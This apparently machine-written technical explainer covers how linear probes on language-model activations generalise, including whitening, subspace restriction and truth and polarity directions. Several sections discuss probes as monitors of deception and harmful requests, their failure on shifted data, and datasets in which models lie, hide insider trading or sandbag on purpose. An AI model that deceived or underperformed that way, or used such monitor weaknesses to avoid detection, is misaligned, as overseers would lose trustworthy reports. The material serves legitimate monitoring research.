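# Choosing which activation subspace a linear probe reads, and how the choice affects generalisation

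## Probes, directions and subspaces

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a chatbot's answer is deceptive. Probes take little compute to train and run, which makes them attractive as monitors for language models. But they are unreliable on data that differs from their training data. A probe can separate true from false statements almost perfectly in one dataset and do no better than guessing in another.

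One explanation for poor generalisation is that activations carry many features at once. Some are part of the concept and others only occur alongside it in the training set, and ordinary training mixes them. If that is right, a probe might generalise better when its designer limits which subspace of the activation it can read.

### Activations and their shape

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer updates the vector at a token in two steps:

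x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step works on one token at a time. Both steps add their output to the vector, a running total that researchers call the residual stream. The final vector is the sum of the initial one and every layer's contribution, so information from an early layer can persist to the end (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

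From here on, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer, either for a single token or averaged over several. A set of labelled texts then gives a set of labelled points in a d-dimensional space. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Llama 3.3 70B, for which d is 8192.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions, called principal components (PCs), are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each. Ying and colleagues estimate that the effective dimensionality of their data is below 100, out of 8192. PCA doesn't use the labels,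 so a high-variance component may be unrelated to the concept under study, and a low-variance component may separate the classes well.

### The probe and its score

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers and fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without changing it. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

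For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

and predicts "yes" when the score is above zero. Here x is the activation, w is a weight vector of the same length and b is an offset. The dot product w·x measures how far the activation lies along w, so the probe reads a single direction and ignores all movement perpendicular to it.

A good score shows that a linear rule can recover the information from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because researchers fit the probe separately, after the model is trained, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Belinkov also reviews a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. Non-linear probes tend to do well on this control too, by memorising the labels, but linear probes do much less well, which is one reason to keep the probe simple.

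Most papers in this field report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives score 2 and −1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank examples backwards. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it measures the quality of the probe's direction and is unaffected by the offset b or the length of w. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still be useless at its existing threshold, for instance by flagging every example in a new dataset.

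### When the data change

A researcher trains the probe on one dataset, the source, and tests it on a different one, the target. A distribution shift is any difference between the two in topic, wording, situation or the correlations among features. Transfer is how well a probe with weights fitted on the source performs on the target.

A probe can fail badly on data unlike its training set. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise malicious requests to language models. One probe on Gemma 3 4B had 98.8% accuracy on data like its training set, but only 7.5% on HarmBench and 11.9% on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests, so it classified nearly all of those requests as harmless. A probe on the larger Gemma 3 27B also did poorly, dropping from 100% to 16.5% on HarmBench and 21.7% on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that such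 probes detect superficial patterns in the wording instead of harmfulness.

With a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions, some direction almost always separates the two classes perfectly, and if one does, infinitely many do. These directions all classify the source examples correctly, so the fitting method determines which one the probe uses.

### Three ways to fit a direction

Logistic regression is the most common. With labels y of +1 and −1, it looks for the w and b that minimise

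(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + τ‖w‖²

The first term is large when an example's score is on the wrong side of zero and shrinks towards zero as the score moves further onto the correct side. The second term penalises long weight vectors, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, the penalty weighs more on directions along which the activations vary little, although it appears to treat all directions equally. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace this bias to the covariance matrix.

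The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The linear discriminant corrects this vector for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting each activation's class mean. Multiplying the direction by Σ⁻¹ turns it away from features that vary a lot within each class.

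*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares the methods on a case where truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, which varies freely among true and false statements alike, lies along (1, 1). The unrelated feature averages out of the class means, so their difference points along (1, 0), but a score along that direction still contains the unrelated feature as noise. The discriminant tilts towards (1, −1), because the unrelated feature contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to a score along that direction. It therefore classifies the source dataset better but points less accurately at truth. Logistic regression tilts in a similar way; Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the discriminant's direction when data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. They apply Σ⁻¹ only when the test data come from the source dataset, and use the plain mean difference elsewhere.

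The evidence doesn't show which estimator transfers best. In Marks and Tegmark's tests on true and false statements, the mean difference generalised about as well as logistic regression on the larger LLaMA-2 models and worse on the smallest. Ying and colleagues compared all three estimators on Llama 3.3 70B and chose logistic regression for its average AUROC across domains. All three return one vector w from the same source data. If a misleading feature lines up with the label throughout that data, it affects the class means as well as the logistic loss.

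### What restricting the subspace does

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. To confine a probe to one, pick k directions, usually perpendicular and of unit length, and stack them as the columns of a matrix U with d rows. The product Uᵀx then gives k numbers, the activation's coordinates along the chosen directions. Train an ordinary probe on those k numbers, with a short weight vector v. Its score is

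v·(Uᵀx) + b = (Uv)·x + b

The two sides are equal because vᵀ(Uᵀx) and (Uv)ᵀx are the same product with the brackets moved. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the whole activation, with weight vector w = Uv = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v_k u_k. So a probe on ten principal components still reads one direction in the full space. Choosing a subspace only restricts where that direction can lie.

A full-space probe, which can use the entire activation, could have found any direction that a restricted probe finds, so the restriction adds no information or flexibility. It also can't improve the penalised fit to the source. When the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, Uv and v have the same length, so the penalty is unchanged, and the best penalised loss inside the subspace can't be lower than the best one overall. If a restricted probe does better on the target, the reason must be that the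 full-space fit to the source produced a direction that suits the target less.

The subspace's dimension, k, determines how much of the probe's direction is learned from the source labels. With k = 1, choosing the subspace fixes the direction except for its sign. With k = d, the full dimension of the activations, the probe can use any direction. For values in between, the researcher chooses the subspace, and the probe's direction within it is learned from the source data. Deleting one direction from the activations also restricts the probe to a subspace, with k = d − 1.

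Many experiments also standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean in the source and dividing by its standard deviation. If D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the weight vector in the original coordinates becomes D⁻¹Uv, and subtracting the mean changes only the offset. The probe therefore still reads one direction in a k-dimensional subspace.

### An example with two features

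Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is a core feature, which equals +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones in both the source and the target. The second is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the source but not in the target. It equals +2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones in the source, and these signs are reversed in the target. All offsets are zero.

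| Weights (core, spurious) | Score of a positive in the source | Score of a positive in the target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The probe with weights (1, 1) classifies every source example correctly and every target example incorrectly, so its AUROC drops from 1 to 0. The probe confined to the core feature is correct on both, though its source scores are smaller. The source data don't show that the spurious feature is unreliable, and it separates the classes there by a wider gap than the core feature does. The difference of class means is (2, 4), so using it as the probe gives the direction (1, 2), the second row, which weights the spurious feature twice as heavily as the core feature.

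A probe can give the spurious feature some weight and still be right. With weights (p, q), a positive target example scores p − 2q, so the probe is right as long as p exceeds 2q. But confining the probe to the wrong subspace is harmful, as the last row shows.

The example also shows why the right subspace can be hard to find. The two features are perfectly correlated in this source, so every point lies on the line through (1, 2). PCA on the source returns (1, 2) as the first component and the perpendicular (2, −1), which has zero variance, as the second. A probe that reads only the first component fails on the target. A probe that reads only the second has nothing to fit, because every source example scores zero on it. Keeping both components returns the probe to the full space. Neither component isolates the core feature, because the two features never vary separately in the source. Choosing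 among source components can help only when they at least partly separate the core and spurious features.

Reversals like this one occur in real data. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2 70B gave to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that relied on how likely the text was would do well on the first set but would tend to rank false statements above true ones in the second.

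### The deception datasets

Much of the work on subspace selection concerns deception, and four datasets recur in it. They come from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe what they contain:

- Roleplaying puts the model in a simple scenario that gives it an opportunity to lie.
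- In insider trading report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
- Insider trading confirm picks up after the model has hidden its use of inside information. A question then asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

The model wrote the responses itself. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each one as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous ones. The datasets differ in topic and wording, and to some degree in the kind of deception. For example, a sandbagging model gives a bad answer to a task, while the trader makes a false statement about its own conduct.

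Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on simpler material than any of these. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training data consists of simple factual statements, each inserted as the model's reply under two instructions, one beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other asking for a deceptive person. Logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which instruction was given. The training data excludes the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe sees the beginning of "The blue whale is the largest mammal" but not the part that determines whether the statement is true. The resulting probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on sandbagging and insider trading, which are very different from its training data. It also flagged some entirely honest responses as deceptive, and follow-up work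 found that probes of this type often do the same with fiction and role-play.

The probe did less well when Natarajan and colleagues built it with the same default instructions on Gemma 2 9B. It averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, with 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. When they instead trained a separate probe on part of each target dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So for nearly every dataset, the activations contained a direction that separated honest from deceptive answers, but training on the instructed facts had usually found a different one. Each of those nine directions may partly reflect spurious features of its own dataset, so the near-perfect scores don't establish that any single direction would work for all of them.

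## Why training favours high-variance directions, and what whitening changes

The penalty term in logistic regression, τ‖w‖², favours high-variance directions, because a weight of a given size adds the same penalty in every direction but changes the score more in directions where the activations vary more. Holstege and colleagues make this precise by rewriting the loss in coordinates where all directions have equal variance.

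### The penalty in whitened coordinates

Start by subtracting the mean activation. Let u_j be the jth principal component, a unit vector, and let λ_j be the variance of the activations along it. The whitened coordinates of an activation are

z_j = (u_j·x) / √λ_j

Each z_j has variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. Now give the probe a matching set of whitened weights:

v_j = √λ_j (u_j·w)

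The square roots cancel in the product v_j z_j = (u_j·w)(u_j·x). Adding up these products over all components gives v·z = w·x, so every example keeps its score. The penalty, however, takes a new form. The components are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared length of w is the sum of its squared coordinates along them:

‖w‖² = Σⱼ (u_j·w)² = Σⱼ v_j²/λ_j

The loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))) + τ Σⱼ v_j²/λ_j

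The whitened weight v_j is how much the score changes when the activation moves one standard deviation along component j. The penalty divides v_j² by the component's variance λ_j, so the same influence on the score is penalised less on a high-variance component.

Suppose one feature has a variance of 25 and another a variance of 1. A whitened weight of 1 on either feature moves the score by 1 per standard deviation. The first feature has a standard deviation of 5, so this corresponds to a weight of 0.2 in the original coordinates, which adds 0.2²τ = τ/25 to the loss. The second feature needs an original weight of 1, which adds τ, or 25 times as much.

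Real activations can be far more uneven than this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first component holds 93.3% of the variance and the second 0.7%. The same whitened weight therefore incurs about 126 times the penalty on the second. In untrained copies of the network, the first component never holds much more than 5%. But models differ widely. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activation values, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in models without such values it takes hundreds.

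### Why removing the penalty doesn't help

On separable data, training still favours high-variance directions when τ is zero. The margin of example i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. As τ shrinks towards zero, penalised logistic regression converges to this classifier's direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with no penalty also converges to this direction, though very slowly. "Shortest" again means the smallest Σ v_j²/λ_j, so the preference for high-variance directions remains. This applies to most probes on language models, because their source data are almost always separable.

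Holstege and colleagues measure the preference with the Rayleigh quotient,

rq(w) = wᵀΣw / wᵀw

where Σ is now the covariance of all the activations together. The quotient is the variance of the activations along w, whatever the length of w. With two uncorrelated features of variance 25 and 1, it is 25 for a probe that reads only the first, 1 for a probe that reads only the second, and 13 for equal weights.

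The preference for high-variance directions disappears in a fully trained probe when there is no penalty on the weights, the classes overlap and there are many examples. Logistic regression then approaches the linear discriminant, as Marks and Tegmark proved for Gaussian classes, and multiplying a feature by 5 only makes its weight 5 times smaller. Whitening therefore does not change the probe's predictions.

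An independent result on linear regression is consistent with this. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied data in which the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature is correlated with that core feature. With no penalty and more examples than dimensions, reliance on the spurious feature is zero on average. It rises as the penalty grows, then falls once the penalty shrinks all the outputs. Under their assumptions, the penalty that minimises error on new data from the source lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A researcher who tunes τ on held-out source data will therefore tend to pick a value that leads to some reliance on the spurious feature.

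### Whitening and standardising

Whitening means training the probe on z instead of x. The penalty is then τ Σ v_j², with the same coefficient for every component. The result is still a linear probe, with weights w = Σⱼ (v_j/√λ_j) u_j in the original coordinates.

Whitening leaves every direction available to the probe. Keeping only the top principal components is nearly the opposite, because it rules out low-variance directions altogether. The choice between them depends on where one expects the core feature to lie. Yoo and Skapars, for example, keep the top 100 components of standardised activations without whitening them, so the penalty still favours those with the highest variance.

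Standardising is weaker than whitening because it equalises the variances of the coordinates but leaves the correlations between them. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the unit vector for their sum and 0.1 along the unit vector for their difference. For the same influence on the score, the squared weight along the difference must therefore be 19 times as large. Whitening brings both variances to 1. The effect of standardising also depends on the choice of axes.

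Whitening is difficult in practice because researchers have to estimate each λ_j from data. With n examples, at most n − 1 of the estimates are above zero, and when n is close to the number of dimensions, some are tiny by chance. Whitening multiplies a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 by 100, and the probe can then use the amplified noise to fit the training labels. Holstege and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which keeps the principal components but adjusts each estimated variance before whitening.

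A cruder remedy adds a constant c to every λ_j. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that, for the linear discriminant, this makes the covariance more equal across directions. It also partly restores the preference for high variance. With c = 1, the discriminant keeps 96% of its weight on a component with variance 25, half on one with variance 1, and only 1% on one with variance 0.01. The constant therefore protects against noise but also suppresses the low-variance directions that whitening was meant to make usable.

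### A synthetic test

Holstege and colleagues tested the method on generated data, where they knew which feature was core and which was spurious. Each of the 1,000 training examples has a label and an attribute, each either +1 or −1. The two agree in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. The core coordinate is the label plus a little noise. The spurious coordinate is the attribute plus the same amount of noise, all multiplied by 5, which gives it about 25 times the variance of the core coordinate. The remaining q coordinates are noise.

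The ordinary probe relies on the spurious coordinate, and its test accuracy falls as q grows. That coordinate disagrees with the label on about 100 training examples, but the probe can memorise those through the noise coordinates. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain why memorising is easy. Weights that point along an example's own noise raise its margin in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, but they change other examples' margins only by about the square root of that number. In their simulation, with 300 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a linear classifier with one input always equal to the label reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data with the spurious correlation reversed.

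With whitening, the probe in Holstege and colleagues' experiment is almost perfect when there are fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still does far better than the ordinary probe when there are more. For the second case, their Theorem 1 gives the values that the max-margin weights approach after whitening as the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow in a fixed ratio. The spurious feature's scale doesn't affect its contribution to the score, because a feature ten times larger gets a weight ten times smaller. For the experiment's settings, the formulas give a core weight of 0.973 and a spurious weight of 0.0042. Since the spurious coordinate is five times larger than the core one, it moves the score by about 0.021, roughly 1/46 of the core feature's contribution.

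The same theorem explains why whitening needs shrinkage. With twice as many noise coordinates as examples, the noise shifts a new example's score by about 0.1 (one standard deviation), which is harmless. With only 1% more noise coordinates than examples, the shift is about 1, as large as the core feature's contribution. In the simulations, whitening without shrinkage did poorly when there were as many noise coordinates as examples.

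The proof also connects whitening to an older estimator, the linear discriminant. When there are more dimensions than examples and the classes are the same size, the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. Its direction is the difference of class means multiplied by the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance, which differs from the linear discriminant only in which covariance is used.

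Marks and Tegmark drop the inverse covariance when they expect the data to shift, while Holstege and colleagues recommend whitening for the same situation. The recommendations differ because they address different kinds of nuisance feature. In Marks and Tegmark's example, the unrelated feature is uncorrelated with the label, so the plain difference of means already gives the right direction. In the synthetic data here, the spurious feature does correlate with the label, so the difference of class means points along (1, 4), mostly towards the spurious coordinate, and applying the inverse covariance corrects it.

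### Results on images and text

Holstege and colleagues then tried whitening on three standard benchmarks in which an attribute is correlated with the label in the training and validation data.

| Benchmark | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
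| MultiNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation word |

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the image tasks and BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to each network's final-layer activations, choosing τ by validation accuracy without using the attribute. Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the probe's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and attribute.

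On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. It was also significantly better than both on CelebA, but the differences on MultiNLI were not significant.

Judging by the Waterbirds figures, standardising alone lowered performance by about 10 points compared with leaving the activations unchanged. Holstege and colleagues attribute whitening's better results to its lowering the Rayleigh quotient more than standardising does. But standardising also lowers the quotient, so a lower quotient doesn't by itself make a probe more robust.

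Whitening added less to methods that already target spurious features. One of these, Deep Feature Reweighting, refits the probe on data with equal numbers of examples from every group, which requires knowing the spurious attribute. Whitening improved this method's results on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks.

In an appendix, Holstege and colleagues repeat the ResNet-50 and BERT comparison with two newer models, the image transformer DINO ViT-B/16 and the language model DeBERTa-v3. The pattern is similar, except that standardising does about as well as whitening on CelebA. These runs used only three random seeds each. None of the four networks is a large generative language model, and all four had been fine-tuned on the benchmark itself, which may have enlarged the spurious feature's variance. A chat model that never saw the probe's labels might have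 less of this problem.

Whitening has worked on larger language models for a different purpose, detecting policy violations. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) whitened the activations of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only responses that complied with a company's policies. They kept 15 components and flagged any response whose whitened activation had an unusually large norm. The method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 86.0%, against 63.8% for the better of two linear probes. Because the task was anomaly detection and the data had no known spurious feature, the result provides little evidence about whether whitening makes a probe transfer.

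### Are high-variance features the spurious ones?

The argument so far depends on the misleading features having high variance. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always the case, and give MultiNLI as a counterexample. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the BERT probe to lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy barely changed. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the probe may need it.

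*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports the second suggestion. A classifier can ignore the director's name in a film review, because swapping it doesn't change the sentiment. But a classifier that predicts contradiction needs to take the word "not" into account, even though it shouldn't answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Using causal tests, *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, do rely on negation words as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The right correction would change how the model uses the feature, which equalising variances doesn't do.

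Sometimes the core feature is the dominant one. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained image networks on handwritten digits with one extra lit pixel whose position also identified the digit. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which learns strong features first, with Muon, an optimiser that learns all features at about the same rate. On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the training pixel had been dim, because it had learned the digit's shape first, and Muon did better if the pixel had been bright. Muon removes a preference similar to the one whitening removes, and whether that helped depended on which feature was stronger.

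In language models, the concept's share of the variance varies widely between tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the share along a probe's truth direction on nine tasks and found values from 0.5% to 29%. The truth direction had the most variance in two tasks, and some perpendicular direction had more in the other seven. Truth therefore doesn't always lie in the low-variance part of the space. These figures don't show how many spurious features there are, because a perpendicular direction with high variance may have nothing to do with the label.

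Even within one dataset, the principal component that best classifies the examples can change with the token. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) took the difference between a model's activations for two opposite versions of each example and classified examples by one principal component at a time. On statements about cities, the first component was 99% accurate at the answer token but 51% accurate at the full stop, where the second component was 97% accurate. On a set of comparisons, numerical and otherwise, the best component went from first to fourth. A rule that favours or discounts directions by variance alone would therefore treat the same concept differently depending on which token is read.

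### What whitening costs

Variance also carries useful information. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, argue that if the large components are mostly signal and the small ones mostly noise, whitening makes a model learn both sets of components at the same speed. The harm is greatest when examples are scarce. Once there are at least as many dimensions as examples, whitening without shrinkage puts all training examples at equal distances from one another, which erases any information about which were alike. Wadia and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal when there are many more examples than dimensions.

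Probes on language models usually have far fewer examples than dimensions. Full whitening would also amplify many directions with very little variance, given the low effective dimensionality that Ying and colleagues estimate. Whitening only within a small set of top components, as Rachmil and colleagues do, avoids most of this noise but loses any core feature outside the set. Whitening may have another drawback, since *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that unpenalised regression probes tend to pick directions that don't behave as expected when researchers intervene on them.

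### Other causes of reliance on spurious features

A probe can go wrong even without high variance. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a case where a probe should succeed. The core feature equals the label, the spurious feature usually agrees with it, and all four combinations of the two features occur in training. The max-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature completely, even when that feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The paper identifies two ways real data depart from this case.

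The first is geometric. In the image datasets they studied, the core features took many dimensions, and fitting more examples with them required a longer weight vector. Fitting only the few examples where the spurious feature is wrong required a much shorter one. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features mainly for the exceptions. Let r be the length needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for the whole dataset. For a spurious feature with values ±1, they prove that its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. At r = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, and at r = 1 it can't be above zero.

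The other comes from stopping gradient descent early. The first step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label on 90% of examples, its weight moves by 0.8 times the feature's size. Later steps shrink as the loss falls, so the spurious feature's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by duplicating the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature. Training to convergence, as Holstege and colleagues did with their probes, largely avoids this problem.

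A noisy core feature is harder to deal with because the spurious feature then adds information about the source labels, so even the best source classifier uses it. Theorem 1 shows how much of this reliance remains after whitening. If the noise in both features rises from 0.1 to 1 while agreement stays at 90%, the spurious feature contributes almost 60% as much to the score as the core feature. In the earlier two-feature example, the features always agree in the source, so whitening only rescales the line of points and the probe still reads (1, 2).

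## A two-dimensional truth subspace

Truth probes are the clearest case where researchers traced a transfer failure to a mixture of two directions. The failure appears when a statement contains the word "not".

### The negation failure

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe that had worked well across topics. The probe was a small neural network, not a linear probe, and read the activations of LLaMA 30B. After training on affirmative statements about animals, cities and other topics, it judged affirmative statements about science with 81–83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated science statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy only to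 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned a spurious feature.

Marks and Tegmark had more success with linear probes on LLaMA-2. Training on statements about cities together with their negations improved generalisation, mostly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons also helped, even though the test sentences looked very different.

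Their explanation was that training on both kinds of statement discourages a probe from using features whose correlation with truth reverses between them. The probability of the text is one such feature, since its correlation with truth reverses between city statements and their negations. They suggested that "close association" is another, since Beijing and China are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

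### An equation for truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model of the activations. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and made a negated version of each dataset by inserting "not". They took the activation at each statement's last token in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and approximated it as

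activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, the truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets, each with its own mean, so μ includes any effect of "not" that is the same for true and false statements.

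| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τ·p is +1 whenever the sentence names the right country, with or without "not". So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not", which fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of close association. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* compared the four versions of each city statement in Llama-2 and found a similar structure, in which three perpendicular directions together encoded truth and polarity. One separated statements by the truth of the unnegated version, as t_P does, and another separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

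Substituting p = +1 and p = −1 into the equation gives

affirmative: μ + τ(t_G + t_P)

negated: μ + τ(t_G − t_P)

The truth direction is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. Suppose a probe trained only on affirmative statements reads t_G + t_P. Compared with the average negated statement, a negated statement with label τ scores

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

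The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not t_G and t_P are perpendicular. The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer and backwards if t_P is longer. If they have the same length, it doesn't separate true from false ones. Setting t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2) gives the earlier two-feature example, with t_G as the core feature and t_P as the spurious one. The two features disagree on negated statements, and that example's source had no cases where they disagreed.

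In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, so an affirmative probe should rank false negated statements above true ones. It did, with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A probe along t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

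The equation also suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra data helped so little. If a share s of the training statements is negated, and true and false statements are equally common, the difference of class means points along

t_G + (1 − 2s)·t_P

An even split between affirmative and negated statements removes t_P completely. But their 550 negated statements were only about 3% of the training set, which would leave about 93% of t_P in place. Their probe was non-linear, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

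### Fitting the directions and counting them

Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P by least squares, minimising

Σ ‖activation − μ − τ·t_G − τ·p·t_P‖²

over all the training statements. When true and false statements are equally common in every dataset, and the affirmative and negated datasets are the same size, the solution is simple:

t_G = average of τ·activation

t_P = average of τ·p·activation

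In that case t_G is exactly half the difference between the mean true activation and the mean false one, so it points in the same direction as a difference-of-means probe trained on the same balanced data. Polarity labels are needed to balance the data and to find t_P, but not to compute t_G.

To test whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's mean, then averaged its true and false statements separately. This left two vectors per dataset and removed variation unrelated to truth. They then ran PCA on these averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. No third component stood out when they added statements joined by "and" or "or", or German translations.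 The pattern was similar in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families.

These percentages apply to the averages. In the raw activations, the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance, so ordinary PCA might not have ranked them first.

Activations also contain truth-related information outside the two-dimensional subspace. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't transfer to other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, which is why they train on equal numbers of statements from each topic. When they added "and" statements to the training data after the deletion, the probe again transferred to "and" and "or" statements on other topics. They therefore describe the truth subspace as at least two-dimensional.

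### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this model and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Its training has four steps:

1. Fit t_G by least squares on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, and keep its weight vector q as the polarity direction.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its dot products with t_G and q.
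4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from those two numbers.

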